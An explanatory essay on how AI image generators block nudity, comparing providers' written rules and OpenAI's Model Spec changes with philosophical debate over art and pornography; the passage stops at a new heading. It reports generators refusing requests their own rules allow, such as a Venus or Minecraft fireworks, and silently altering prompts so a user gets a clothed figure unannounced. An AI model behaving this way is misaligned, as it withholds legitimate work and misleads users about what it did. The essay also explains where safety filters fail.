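# Nudity rules for AI image generators: classical art, sacred images and fan works

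## How image generators block nudity, and why the rules are disputed

A text-to-image generator makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Its provider is the company that runs it or releases the model behind it. Most large providers forbid or limit nudity and sexual content, mainly to prevent sexual images of children, fake nudes of real people and the exposure of minors to adult material. The rules also block pictures that few people would call harmful, and much of the dispute is about those.

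Artistic nudity means an unclothed body in a work whose main purpose is not sexual arousal. Sexual content means images that show sexual acts or aim to arouse. Many rules treat the two separately, although people have long disagreed about where to draw the line between them.

Sandro Botticelli's *Birth of Venus*, painted in the 1480s, shows the goddess standing naked on a shell. It hangs in the Uffizi and is widely reproduced. People who ask a generator for a similar picture want a nude, but usually not a sexual one. Hindu and Buddhist art includes unclothed deities whose nakedness has religious meaning. Painters often show the Hindu goddess Kali in little more than a garland of severed heads and a skirt of severed arms, and Tibetan Buddhist painting includes *yab-yum*, a male and a female deity in sexual embrace, as an image of compassion joined with wisdom. Fan art poses a different problem,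 because fans who draw adult characters from games or television series undressed often intend the pictures to be erotic, but the people shown do not exist.

### From prompt to picture

Image generators differ internally but share a basic design, described in *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026). A text encoder turns the prompt into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its meaning. A larger network then builds a picture to fit those numbers, usually in a compressed form rather than pixel by pixel. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it in steps. Flow-matching models take a straighter path from noise to picture and may need fewer steps. Autoregressive models build the picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes text word by word. All of them learn from very large collections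 of captioned images.

Generators still miscount because none of these designs contains an explicit rule such as "exactly four objects". They turn words into pixels entirely through a learned mapping. There is no obvious place in that mapping for a rule like "no nudity, except in the manner of an old master" either, so providers enforce much of it through separate checks outside the model.

### Where a nudity rule can act

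Providers can start blocking nudity before training, by running a nudity classifier, a program that scores images for nudity, over the training data and removing what it flags. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, measured what this kind of filtering achieves. They trained the same model several times, varying the number of training images and the share that were unsafe, and had each version make 10,000 pictures, 9,000 of them from prompts meant to provoke unsafe results. With 9.6 per cent unsafe training images, 26.4 per cent of the output was unsafe. With none, 16.6 per cent still was. These figures cover nine categories of unsafe content, including weapons and self-harm, not just nudity. But nudity and sexual content followed the training mix more closely than any other category, presumably because a model needs examples to learn what a naked body looks like, whereas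 humiliation depends on context. On harmless prompts, around 1 per cent of every version's output was unsafe.

Even after the team removed every training image that any of four classifiers had flagged, 13.6 per cent of the output was unsafe. They suspect that the model combines individually safe elements into unsafe pictures. Further training on entirely safe images pushed their cleanest model's rate of unsafe output back up, from 16.6 to 25.3 per cent. McDowell (2026), in *Our Approach to Child Safety*, says that Runway, a provider of image and video tools, keeps sexual content involving adults, as well as minors, out of its training data. The possibility of such recombination may help to explain why it also excludes adult content.

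A training filter sorts pictures before anyone has made a request, so it can judge a Botticelli, a medical plate and a pornographic still only by their looks and captions. Undoing its mistakes also takes a lot of computing. *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) puts retraining Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator, at more than 150,000 hours on high-end graphics chips. Friedrich's team found no measurable loss of picture quality from filtering, but their main quality tests used captions of everyday photographs, which would hardly show whether a model had become worse at painting nudes. A provider can instead edit a finished model to remove a concept, but *When Safety Collides* (2026) warns that this may also degrade harmless pictures. Both methods are attractive because they last. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without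 the provider's checks, but restoring what the model never learned is harder than deleting a check.

Prompt checks screen the text a user types. The simplest look for forbidden words. A common refinement, which *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) gives as a formula, turns the prompt into an embedding and rejects it if it lies within a set distance of any entry in a stored list of unsafe prompts. Some providers now use a language model to judge the prompt against their policy, as OpenAI does, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026).

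All of these work only from the words of a request. Take "Leda and the Swan", the Greek myth in which Zeus, in the shape of a swan, seduces or rapes a queen of Sparta. The title contains nothing that a word list would block, but a language model may well connect it with a sexual subject that Renaissance painters treated many times. Neither method checks the picture itself, which could show anything from a clothed woman beside a bird to the sexual act. Word lists can also block harmless requests, such as one for a nude lipstick, because any such list is likely to include "nude". Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) observe in *OVERT*, a large set of test prompts, that some models rely heavily on keywords whatever the context. Several refused to illustrate things like fireworks destroying buildings in the video game Minecraft.

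Many generators also edit pictures that users upload. These uploads need their own check, because an easy way to make a fake nude of a classmate is to start from a photograph. To detect child abuse images, providers use hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of the file with fingerprints of known material. This finds only images that have already been catalogued, so both Runway and OpenAI, in *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse*, describe adding a classifier to catch new ones. An upload check can distinguish a photograph from an oil painting, but it can't establish consent, because a holiday photo of an adult in a swimsuit has the same pixels whether its subject or a former partner uploaded it.

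When an image generator is built into a chatbot, the language model that receives the request can refuse it before any picture is made. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes this as the first line of defence. The user's purpose is most likely to come up at this stage, for example if they mention that the picture is for a lecture on the Renaissance, but nobody can verify the claim. The program may also change the request instead of refusing it. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* found that Google's Nano Banana Pro modifies prompts to make the picture safer, while Seedream 4.5 either blocks a request or lets it through. A user who asks for Botticelli's Venus could therefore get a Venus in a dress, with no sign that the program had changed anything.

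The last check is on the finished picture. The developers of Stable Diffusion shipped a safety checker that scores each image and masks the ones it flags. Such a check can use the skin, pose and style in the image, but has no information about why anyone asked for it. That is a problem for rules based on intent. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), a guide to its free moderation tool, says the "sexual" category covers content "meant to arouse sexual excitement", and a picture alone is weak evidence of what somebody meant. (The tool's category for sexual content involving minors accepts text only, so a developer who relied on it alone would have no such check on images.) OpenAI's September 2026 card describes a monitor that handles both words and pictures and that the company trained to reason about the intent behind a prompt. This helps, but any judgment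 of intent is still a guess based on what the user typed.

An output check can also give different results for the same prompt, because each run produces a new picture. In *June 2026 (Theme: Through Time)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that a prompt for a beautiful woman eating pizza in a "unique setting" worked the first time but was then blocked as "sexual", even after the user went back to the original settings. This is one person's account, but images that score near the blocking threshold would produce that pattern.

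### Two kinds of error and one threshold

A classifier typically returns a score, such as a number between 0 and 1, and the provider chooses the threshold above which the system blocks. A false positive is an acceptable image or prompt that the classifier marks as unsafe, and a false negative is an unacceptable one that it lets through. Recall is the share of unacceptable items that it catches. The table gives invented figures for one classifier and 1,000 pictures. The rule forbids 100 of the pictures and allows 900, including 60 paintings of nudes.

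| Block above a score of | Forbidden pictures caught (recall) | False negatives | False positives | Painted nudes among the false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70 of 100 (70%) | 30 | 8 of 900 | 7 of 60 |
| 0.5 | 90 of 100 (90%) | 10 | 40 of 900 | 33 of 60 |
| 0.2 | 98 of 100 (98%) | 2 | 120 of 900 | 57 of 60 |

Lowering the classifier's threshold from 0.8 to 0.2 cuts the misses from 30 to 2 but raises the wrongful blocks from 8 to 120. For art, the right-hand column matters most. At 0.2 the system wrongly blocks 13 per cent of all allowed pictures but 95 per cent of the painted nudes, because cats and landscapes score near zero while a Venus scores almost as high as pornography. A provider could therefore truthfully report a modest overall rate of wrongful blocks while blocking nearly every painted nude. If a Venus and a pornographic picture get the same score, no threshold can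 separate them, and the system needs a better classifier or more information, such as the words of the request.

OpenAI's 2025 addendum says that the company tuned its classifier for detecting children in uploaded photographs to label doubtful cases "child". In OpenAI's test, the classifier found 97 per cent of the photorealistic children, but about one in five of the pictures it labelled "child" belonged under another label. The company accepted that some young-looking adults would be labelled "child".

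Using several checks in a row lets fewer prohibited images through but blocks more acceptable requests, since a request has to pass every check. Two independent checks that each stop 5 per cent of acceptable requests will together stop nearly 10 per cent. In *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), OpenAI reported that its users were making 4 billion images a week. At that scale, one wrongful block per thousand would come to about 4 million a week.

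Over-refusal is the corresponding mistake by a whole generator, when it declines a request that its provider's own rules allow. Cheng and colleagues count a refusal when the generator returns no image or a fully masked one, so they miss cases where a user asks for a nude Venus and gets a clothed one. If a provider bans all nudity, blocking a nude Venus is correct under its rules, and a user who objects is disputing the rules themselves, but if the provider allows artistic nudity, the same block is an error that engineers might fix. Cheng and colleagues concede that no universal definition of a harmful prompt exists, so every count of over-refusals, including the scores that OpenAI published in 2025, depends on somebody's policy.

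### Four concerns under one rule

A single ban on nudity often serves four concerns that have little to do with one another.

Sexual images of children are the most serious category, and few people object to a strict threshold for them. Runway permanently bans offenders and sent 516 reports in 2025 to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such cases. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, some classifiers that detect such images learn from real abuse material and others from proxies, and the latter can miss abuse where the child's face is out of view or the nudity is not explicit. A classifier that relies on bare skin and a young face could also flag a painted Cupid.

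Non-consensual intimate imagery means real or generated nude or sexual images of a real person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. It is wrong because the person did not consent, so a ban on nudity is an imprecise way to prevent it. More realistic generators make the problem worse, as OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 about its own generator.

The concern about minors seeing adult material depends on the viewer's age. A picture unsuitable for a ten-year-old may be acceptable for the child's parents, so a provider that could reliably determine users' ages would not need to ban it for everyone. OpenAI already applies tighter limits to users it believes are under 18.

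Providers also block nudity to avoid causing offence and being associated with it. Joanne Jang, who oversaw model behaviour at OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that the company had tried to separate discomfort arising from staff members' own opinions from the potential for real-world harm, BGR reported. She also argued that employees of AI companies should not decide what other people may create, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*. Some providers have much narrower rules than a ban on offensive images. Friedrich and colleagues point out that a model released with safeguards only against illegal material, such as child abuse images and non-consensual intimate imagery, can meet its own standard and still count as unsafe on a broader list.

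A painted Venus may offend some viewers, and some parents may not want children to see it, although school groups see the original. Botticelli's Birth of Venus shows no child and no living person, but small changes to the request can alter that. Many other paintings of Venus include Cupid as a naked child. Asking for the same scene "as a photograph" produces a realistic woman who may resemble a real person, and asking for Venus with a named actress's face produces a fake nude of that actress.

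A devout Hindu may object both to a sexualised image of Kali and to a filter that classes a sacred image of her as indecent. *Yab-yum* is an even harder case because it shows a sexual act, so it counts as sexual content under the usual definition, whatever its purpose.

Fan art of an adult character raises no question of consent if the character exists only on paper, but a character from a live-action series has an actor's face, so the actor's consent is at issue. Age is also hard to judge. A character may be thirty in the story but drawn with large eyes and a small chin, and a check on the finished image can use only the drawing. An exception for art would do little for openly erotic fan works. Their defenders have to argue that adults may look at sexual pictures of invented adults, and the dispute then shifts to how a provider can tell which users are adults.

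## What providers' published rules say about nudity

Providers publish their rules on nudity in several kinds of document, and one company's documents can conflict. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with the service. OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. Help pages and the system cards for new models add detail about images. A company that releases an open-weight model puts its conditions in the licence or on the download page, because it has no other way to bind people who run the model on their own hardware.

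OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, do not mention nudity. They forbid non-consensual intimate content, sexual violence, the sexualisation of anyone under 18 and the exposure of minors to sexual material. An adult who asks for a nude of an invented adult, such as Venus, breaks none of these rules. However, OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has discouraged erotica since its first version in 2024, so the model may decline a request that the usage policies allow.

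### Where providers draw the line

The rules discussed here date from 2024 and 2025, except for OpenAI's. Companies often revise their policies, so any of these rules may have changed, but together they illustrate the main ways of writing a nudity rule.

Midjourney, one of the first popular image generators, chose a blanket ban on nudity. Its community guidelines, as of 2024, prohibited adult content and gore, and counted nudity, sexual organs and even people in showers as adult content. They made no distinction between paintings and photographs. A nude Venus breaks such a rule, and so does any undressed fan character. An image of a nude Kali may also count as gore because of her severed heads and arms. A blanket ban lets artists predict what will be refused, and the engineers who build the checks don't have to guess anyone's purpose, but it excludes a large part of the history of art.

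Other companies allow some nudity but ban explicit images. In 2024, Adobe's guidelines for its generative tools, including the image generator Firefly, banned pornographic material and "explicit nudity" without defining "explicit". If it means showing genitals, the rule allows Botticelli's Venus, whose hair and hand cover her groin, but bans Michelangelo's *David*, which hardly anyone regards as pornography. If it means a sexual pose, the rule allows both. Users can't tell from the guidelines which meaning Adobe's checks follow.

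Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, was more specific. Its acceptable use policy, in force from July 2025, prohibited sexually explicit content and listed sexual intercourse, sexual acts and sexual violence under that heading. On a plain reading, the policy allows *David*, the Venus and Kali, as well as fan images of adult characters who are undressed but not having sex. It would prohibit *yab-yum*, which shows two deities in sexual union, because the list has no exception for religious meaning.

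Google's rule on sexual content depends on the purpose of the image. Its Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy of December 2024 gave material created for pornography or sexual gratification as its example of forbidden sexual content. *Yab-yum* images should pass, since Buddhist painters made them for meditation and worship. A fully clothed fan character in a provocative pose might not, if the picture is meant to arouse. A purpose test can therefore be looser than a nudity ban for sacred art and stricter for fan art. It is also the hardest to apply, because any check has to infer the purpose from a few words and a picture.

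Google also said in its policy that it might make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit outweighed the harm. This wording lets Google permit an erotic painting but doesn't entitle an art historian to one, so a user whose request fails cannot show that Google has broken its own rule.

Meta's best-known exception for art is in its Community Standards, the rules for posts on Facebook and Instagram, which have for years permitted photographs of paintings and sculptures of nude figures. This protects a person who posts a photograph of the Venus in the Uffizi. It is much less clear that it protects someone who posts a new Venus from an image generator, because that picture is in the style of a painting but is not a photograph of one. The exception also doesn't settle what Meta's own image generator will make, since it is a rule about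 posts.

The narrowest rules apply only to real people and to children. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, prohibited pornographic depictions of a person's likeness and the sexualisation of children in its January 2025 acceptable use policy, but had no general clause against nudity. Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image models, listed "non-consensual nudity" and illegal pornography among the prohibited uses of its open-weight model FLUX.1 dev in 2024. Rules like these allow images of Venus, Kali and *yab-yum*, as well as erotic drawings of invented adults, at least where the law permits them, but not erotic drawings with a recognisable actor's face.

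Rules against fake nudes of real people made without their consent leave other art unrestricted. They do not keep children from seeing adult material, so a company that adopts one needs a separate way to protect minors. They also depend on someone recognizing the person depicted. A classifier can detect a naked body far more easily than it can tell that the face belongs to a former classmate, and Black Forest Labs cannot see what people make on their own computers with a downloaded model.

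| Provider and document | Nudity named apart from sexual content? | Context exception? | Covers images? | Real people treated separately? | Adult setting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, usage policies, November 2026 | No, nudity does not appear | No general one; OpenAI may exempt approved partners from some rules | Yes, all services | Yes | No |
| OpenAI, Model Spec, October 2025 | No, the rule concerns erotica | Yes: scientific, historical, news, artistic and other contexts | Yes | Not in the rule; a note rules out sexual deepfakes | Under consideration |
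| Google, prohibited use policy, December 2024 | No, the test is sexual purpose | Yes, at Google's discretion | Yes | Yes | No |
| Midjourney, community guidelines, 2024 | Yes, and banned | No | Yes | Partly: no offensive images of public figures | No |
| Adobe, generative AI guidelines, 2024 | Yes, if "explicit" | No | Yes | Through general privacy rules | No |
| Stability AI, acceptable use policy, July 2025 | No, the list concerns sexual acts | No | Yes | Yes | No |
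| xAI, acceptable use policy, January 2025 | No | No | Yes | Yes, this is the main rule | Not in the policy; Grok later gained a "spicy" setting |
| Black Forest Labs, FLUX.1 dev conditions, 2024 | Only when non-consensual | No | Yes | Yes | No, users run the model themselves |

A policy that doesn't mention nudity can be more permissive than one that does. Midjourney explicitly banned nudity, whereas OpenAI's usage policies and xAI's 2025 policy don't mention it and so implicitly allow it. This implicit permission is weaker than a clause allowing artistic nudity, which a customer could cite if a generator refused to paint a Venus.

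### How OpenAI's wording on erotica changed

OpenAI has published more of its reasoning than most providers, and successive versions of its Model Spec show how a company's rules can change. In the first version, from May 2024, OpenAI asked its assistant to avoid content that would be out of place in a professional setting, such as erotica. That test is hard to apply to art, because nudes are ordinary in some professional settings, such as the Uffizi. One example in the document was a request for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, which the assistant was supposed to refuse (Michigan Public, 2024).

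Joanne Jang of OpenAI already doubted that answer. She told the broadcaster that the chatbot should perhaps write such a story as a form of creative expression, and that the principle might extend to images and videos that were neither abusive nor illegal. She said that "content involving sexuality or nudity is important to our users" in some creative work.

The February 2025 version dropped the workplace test. It kept a ban on erotica but allowed it in creative, historical and similar contexts. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* presented the revision as a commitment to letting people create "without arbitrary restrictions", and said the company intended the new text to cover every reason its models should refuse. If it does, refusing to paint a Venus is a mistake unless a rule in the Spec supports the refusal.

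A month later OpenAI built an image generator into ChatGPT, with a policy that aimed to prevent "erotic or sexually exploitative imagery". The phrase has no exception for art or history. One way to reconcile the two texts is to treat the image policy as a stricter rule for a riskier medium. OpenAI stressed at the launch that the generator could produce photorealistic pictures and transform images that users supplied. People can mistake a realistic generated nude for a photograph of a real person, which isn't a risk with a written story.

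Alternatively, OpenAI may have used "erotic" to mean something other than artistic, in which case both documents permit the Venus and differ only over art meant to arouse. The Spec would allow Japanese *shunga* prints, which show sex in detail and now hang in major museums, as historical or creative works, but the image policy would not. On either reading, the phrase doesn't cover a nude that isn't erotic.

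The version of the Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published on 27 October 2025 is more exact. It tells the assistant not to produce erotica, extreme gore or scenes of illegal or non-consensual sex, except in "scientific, historical, news, artistic or other contexts where sensitive content is appropriate". OpenAI states that the rule covers text, audio and "visual content", so the Spec has no separate standard for pictures, though an image product may have extra limits.

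By then OpenAI had replaced the February version's "creative" with "artistic". OpenAI may have meant nothing by the change, but the words are not equivalent, since almost any fan drawing is creative, while people can argue for years about whether it is artistic. The last part of the exception is close to circular because it allows sensitive content wherever sensitive content is appropriate. This leaves the decision to the model's judgment and gives anyone who objects little basis for an appeal.

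OpenAI also ranks its rules by who can change them. The ban on sexual content involving minors is at "root" level, so no instruction can override it. It applies to fiction as well as real events, and the only exception is non-graphic discussion, as in sex education. The rule on erotica is one step lower, at "system" level, so OpenAI can vary it for a particular product or group of users, but developers and users cannot. A museum that builds a teaching app on one of these models cannot switch the erotica rule off, but it can tell the model that the app is about Renaissance painting, which the model may treat as an artistic or historical context.

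Works by the same artist can fall under different levels. A reclining Venus by a Renaissance master raises at most a question of context. But some Renaissance painters also placed a boyish Cupid in a plainly erotic scene with her, as Bronzino did in the 1540s, and a generated copy of that painting would probably fall under the absolute ban, regardless of the original's age or fame. Few people would want OpenAI to make an exception.

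### What the exception covers

The October 2025 Spec changed the approved response to the train story. The response now declines to be sexually explicit but still writes a steamy story without graphic detail, and OpenAI marks an explicit continuation as a violation. So OpenAI had moved its limit for fiction from sex as a subject to explicit depictions of it.

The example also narrows the exception for art. A short story is a creative work, and if that were enough to make the context "artistic", the explicit version would have been acceptable too. OpenAI must therefore have meant something more by the word, perhaps a serious artistic purpose that the user has made clear, but it doesn't say what.

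Botticelli's Venus does not need the exception, because the rule restricts erotica without mentioning nudity, and few people would call the painting erotica. Kali's nakedness is allowed for the same reason, but the rule also covers extreme gore, so a detailed picture of her skirt of severed arms may need the exception. It is less certain whether *yab-yum* qualifies. The Spec does not list religion among its contexts, but "other contexts" could include it, and a 17th-century Tibetan painting is also historical. A model has good reason to make the picture if it recognises the subject, but to refuse if it recognises only two naked figures in sexual union.

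Erotic fan art of adult characters is the hardest case. By analogy with the train story, the model should draw two characters in a charged embrace but decline to draw them having sex. The word "artistic" would not permit the explicit picture unless OpenAI interprets it more broadly for drawings than for prose. Narrower prohibitions like xAI's would allow the picture without an exception, as long as the characters are adults and don't have a real person's face.

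The Spec also lets the model transform sensitive content that the user has supplied, even if it would not create that content from scratch, as long as it adds nothing disallowed. OpenAI's examples are mostly about text, such as translation and correcting grammar. Applied to pictures, the principle suggests that a generator may remove stains from a scan of an erotic engraving, because this adds no erotic content, but may not undress a clothed woman in a photograph, because it would have to invent what the rule forbids.

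The principle would not work for photographs on its own, because OpenAI asks the model to assume that users have the rights to whatever they upload. By contrast, OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), a help page for ChatGPT and the video generator Sora, barred users from editing an image of any real individual without that person's explicit consent. Read literally, this rule would stop a user from brightening a snapshot of a friend who hadn't agreed. OpenAI's usage policies of November 2026 are less sweeping on likeness in general. They forbid using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". An obvious caricature of an actor as a fantasy character might be acceptable under that clause. A nude caricature would still fall under the separate ban on non-consensual intimate content, which doesn't require the image to be realistic.

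### The revisions of 2026

OpenAI has changed its Model Spec several times since October 2025. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced principles for users aged 13 to 17 that December. *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes an update of 18 August 2026 that covered how the model should relate to teenagers and handle false premises, among other things. None of the changes listed in the notes concerns erotica, though the notes also mention a few small changes without listing them.

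The largest revision came on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. According to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on the German AI site KIberblick, OpenAI also removed most of the detailed style instructions and added principles on social norms. These principles could affect how the model handles nudity, because norms about naked bodies vary so much between countries and religions, but they could as easily make it more cautious as more tolerant.

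The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged them "philosophically and practically similar". The red-line principles, which rule out child abuse material, did not change, and the ranking of instructions stayed fundamentally the same. His verdict makes it unlikely that the update generally permitted erotica or set a separate standard for images, but it covers the whole document, so one sentence on erotica could have changed modestly. The October 2025 wording is therefore the best guide to OpenAI's present position on erotic images, though the rule now in force may be worded differently.

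Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. The erotica rule of October 2025 already had this weakness. Its two examples, the train story and a factual question about sexual intercourse, were both requests for text. A single example with a painting would have settled more than the list of contexts does. OpenAI could have shown the model's answer to a request for a reclining nude in the manner of Titian, or for a couple in *yab-yum*, which would have given designers of over-refusal tests a standard to compare their results with.

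### Jang's case against deciding for users

Jang, by then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, gave the fullest argument for looser image rules in an essay two days after the March 2025 launch. She wrote that OpenAI was moving from blanket refusals to "a more precise approach focused on preventing real-world harm". She asked the company to be humble about how much it didn't know and ready to adapt as it learned. She also argued that employees should not decide what other people may create, and that people who write rules find it much easier to imagine harms than to value good uses nobody has thought of yet.

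A single fake nude of a schoolgirl harms her and leads to a news story and perhaps a lawsuit, but a company would not notice a thousand illustrators who wanted a Venus and gave up. Staff who respond to the complaints they receive will therefore tighten the rule each time, even if the total loss to artists is large. Cultural differences make this worse, since a reviewer in California and a worshipper in Kolkata are likely to see a picture of Kali differently.

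Staff who write a rule against "real-world harm" still have to decide whether a sexualised picture of a goddess harms her worshippers or merely offends them, even though the standard sounds more objective than taste. Declining to make an image is also different from forbidding people to create it, since an illustrator whom ChatGPT turns away can paint the Venus by hand or run an open-weight model. That difference matters somewhat less now that a few generators make billions of images a week, because their default settings shape much of what people see.

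Jang's argument applies best to pictures that involve no one except the person who asks for them. It gives no reason to relax the rules on children or on fake nudes of real people, where the harm to others is plain. It tends to support allowing erotic drawings of invented adults, at least when the user is an adult. OpenAI did not go that far in 2025. The changes that drew attention that week concerned public figures, hateful symbols and requests about racial features, and the image policy still aimed to prevent erotic pictures.

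OpenAI's October 2025 Spec did not name the harm that its erotica rule prevents. In a note beneath the rule, OpenAI reported that many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode" and that it was exploring one, while ruling out sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. If the company was worried that minors might see the pictures, the rule ought to depend on the user's age. If it was worried about its reputation, the rule may make business sense, but it has little to do with preventing harm to users.

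### From the written rule to the blocked picture

OpenAI wrote in the October 2025 version of its Spec that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect" the document, and KIberblick quotes the same admission from October 2026. OpenAI also acknowledges that the public text may leave out some details, so a user who has read all of it may still not know which instructions decided a particular request.

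OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, the system card for an earlier release in 2026, describes separate checks that an image request must also pass. The language model may treat a request for *yab-yum* as historical, but a later check may still block the result. For OpenAI's services in general, its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching and blocklists among the automated tools, and a blocklist cannot make exceptions for context.

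*OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, a thread on the company's developer forum, complains about the gap between policy and practice. It calls for an adult mode with age checks and accuses OpenAI of sterilising art. The opening post reports that ChatGPT said it would never allow explicit content, although Sam Altman, the chief executive, had announced in October 2025 that adults would be able to have erotica. The writer asks what OpenAI counts as erotica. This is a fair question, but the thread is weak evidence, because a chatbot may be wrong about its own rules and one frustrated user's account cannot show how often such refusals happen.

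OpenAI's safety tests do not answer that question either. For the *ChatGPT Images 2.5* card, the company ran prompts it had designed to produce forbidden images, in categories such as violence and sexual content. These tests can measure how many forbidden images get through, but measuring how many acceptable images the system blocks would take a separate set of harmless requests. OpenAI also warns that the figures do not indicate how common such prompts are in ordinary use.

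A user who believes that OpenAI has wrongly blocked an image of Venus can appeal, and OpenAI promises in its usage policies to try to correct mistakes. Most people would instead reword the prompt until something gets through. That may be risky, because OpenAI forbids "circumventing our safeguards" in the same policies and says that people who do so may lose access. It does not explain there whether this applies to someone trying to get an image that the rules allow.

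## Arguments over where art ends and pornography begins

To count false positives, a researcher must first decide which pictures the system should have allowed. With nudes, that decision can determine the result. A researcher who labels every artwork "safe" will count many more false positives than one who regards some Renaissance engravings as pornography.

Philosophers disagree about whether a picture can be both art and pornography. If no picture can be both, a provider can ban pornography and allow art without contradicting itself. Otherwise, its rules must also say whether to allow pictures that are both.

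### Levinson's argument from attention

The American philosopher Jerrold Levinson is the best-known defender of a strict line between art and pornography. In his encyclopedia entry *Erotic art* (1998), he wrote that pornography lacks any artistic intent and aims to degrade its subject as well as arouse. In *Pornographic Art* (2001), Kieran replied that a definition cannot settle the matter. He argued that most novels and greetings cards also have little artistic merit, yet nobody infers that a novel can't be art.

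Levinson made a better argument in 2005, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Erotic Art* reproduces its steps. Erotic art aims at aesthetic experience, which requires the viewer to attend to the medium, such as the brushwork, the composition and the handling of the subject, and so to treat the picture as partly opaque. Pornography aims at sexual arousal and release, which requires the viewer to look through the picture to the body, as if the surface were transparent. The argument concludes that because these two ways of looking are incompatible, nothing can be both erotic art and pornography or, in its weakest version, nothing can succeed as both at once.

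Eaton (2018), in *'A Lady on the Street but a Freak in the Bed'*, illustrates the idea by noting that the better a pane of glass works as stained glass, the worse it would work as a windscreen. Levinson allows erotic art some sexual effect, which he calls stimulation and distinguishes from full physical arousal. But sexual thoughts commonly lead to arousal, so the distinction is hard to apply to a person, let alone to a picture.

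Hans Maes, one of Levinson's main critics, accepted the premises for the sake of argument but disputed the last step. In *Art or Porn* (2011) he pointed out that an artist can seek incompatible responses from different viewers, at different times or in different parts of a work. *The Maltese Falcon* has a seven-minute shot that most people don't notice on first viewing because the story absorbs them, and that film students later admire. An erotic picture could work the same way. Levinson had trouble accounting for Egon Schiele, the Austrian artist who made some explicit drawings for male patrons to use as pornography. Levinson suggested, among other things, that Schiele also had an equally strong artistic intention. Maes observes that this concedes the combination of artistic and pornographic intentions that Levinson had set out to rule out.

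Eaton objects that Renaissance critics praised painters for making viewers forget the painted surface. The writer Ludovico Dolce admired Titian's *Venus and Adonis* because the goddess seemed alive, and said that no man could look at her without a stirring of the blood. He saw the painter's skill and the sexual effect as the same achievement. Levinson may still be right that it is hard to study brushwork while aroused, but that depends on the viewer's state at the time, which no check on a picture can detect.

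Christy Mag Uidhir reached the same conclusion by a different argument, that pornography succeeds if it arouses by any means, whereas art that aims to arouse succeeds only if it does so in a particular manner. Maes replied that one work can meet both standards, just as one throw of a ball can win two games with different rules. He added that, by the same reasoning, Cellini's golden salt cellar would not be art, since any container that dispenses salt is a successful salt cellar.

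### The other contrasts, tried on Leda and on temple carvings

In *Who Says Pornography Can't Be Art?*, Maes surveyed the distinctions people have drawn between art and pornography. He found that they describe typical cases well. For example, Rembrandt's *Bathsheba* differs from *Hustler* magazine in nearly every proposed respect. But the distinctions fail as strict tests because they would class some acknowledged artworks as pornography. Leda and the Swan is a good test case because its subject is a sexual act. So are the temples at Khajuraho in central India, mostly from the 10th and 11th centuries, where carvings of couples and groups having sex appear alongside many more carvings of gods, musicians and dancers.

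A common view is that art shows a person and pornography shows an object. The philosopher Roger Scruton's example was Titian's *Venus of Urbino*, in which he thought the face held the viewer's attention, rather than the sexual organs. Kieran's counterexample is Correggio's *Jupiter and Antiope*, whose sleeping nude shows no sign of thought. Correggio's *Leda*, from around 1530, fits Scruton's view better, because Leda smiles and seems to enjoy herself. But an 18th-century owner, Louis, Duke of Orléans, cut out her head, apparently because he found the picture indecent, so her visible pleasure may have made it worse for him. The carved lovers at Khajuraho have stylised faces that hardly differ between panels, so they are barely individuals by Scruton's standard, though few people would call them pornography for that reason.

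Another way to separate art from pornography is to say that art invites contemplation and pornography arouses. The art historian Kenneth Clark told a British inquiry into pornography in the 1970s that art loses its true character when it becomes "an incentive to action". Maes answers that religious paintings and political novels are often meant to move people to act. Erotic paintings could also serve a practical purpose. Giulio Mancini, physician to Pope Urban VIII, recommended them for rooms where married couples slept together, because he thought that seeing them helped to produce beautiful and healthy children. The temple carvings don't quite fit either contemplation in Clark's sense or arousal. Scholars have explained them as signs of good fortune, as images of union with the divine and as a picture of the desires that a worshipper leaves outside the shrine.

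Critics also call pornography formulaic and art original, but art can be formulaic too. Dozens of artists have painted Leda and the swan in a handful of poses, and Indian temple sculptors worked within strict conventions. Maes notes that Canterbury Cathedral has all the standard features of Gothic architecture and is no worse for it. The contrast would be far too broad for image generators. They learn from millions of existing pictures, so their images of almost any subject would count as formulaic.

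Distinguishing loving sex from abusive sex seems more promising because the distinction concerns harm, but it can be hard to apply to a picture alone. Many painters gave Leda a willing expression, although her story is one of deception or rape, so a reviewer who looked only at the picture would pass it and one who knew the myth might not. Helen Longino, a feminist philosopher, limited pornography to material that endorses degradation, because an artist can depict a rape in order to condemn it. Whether a work endorses degradation depends on what it communicates as a whole, which a classifier that scores bare skin and body positions cannot measure.

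### Title, owner and room

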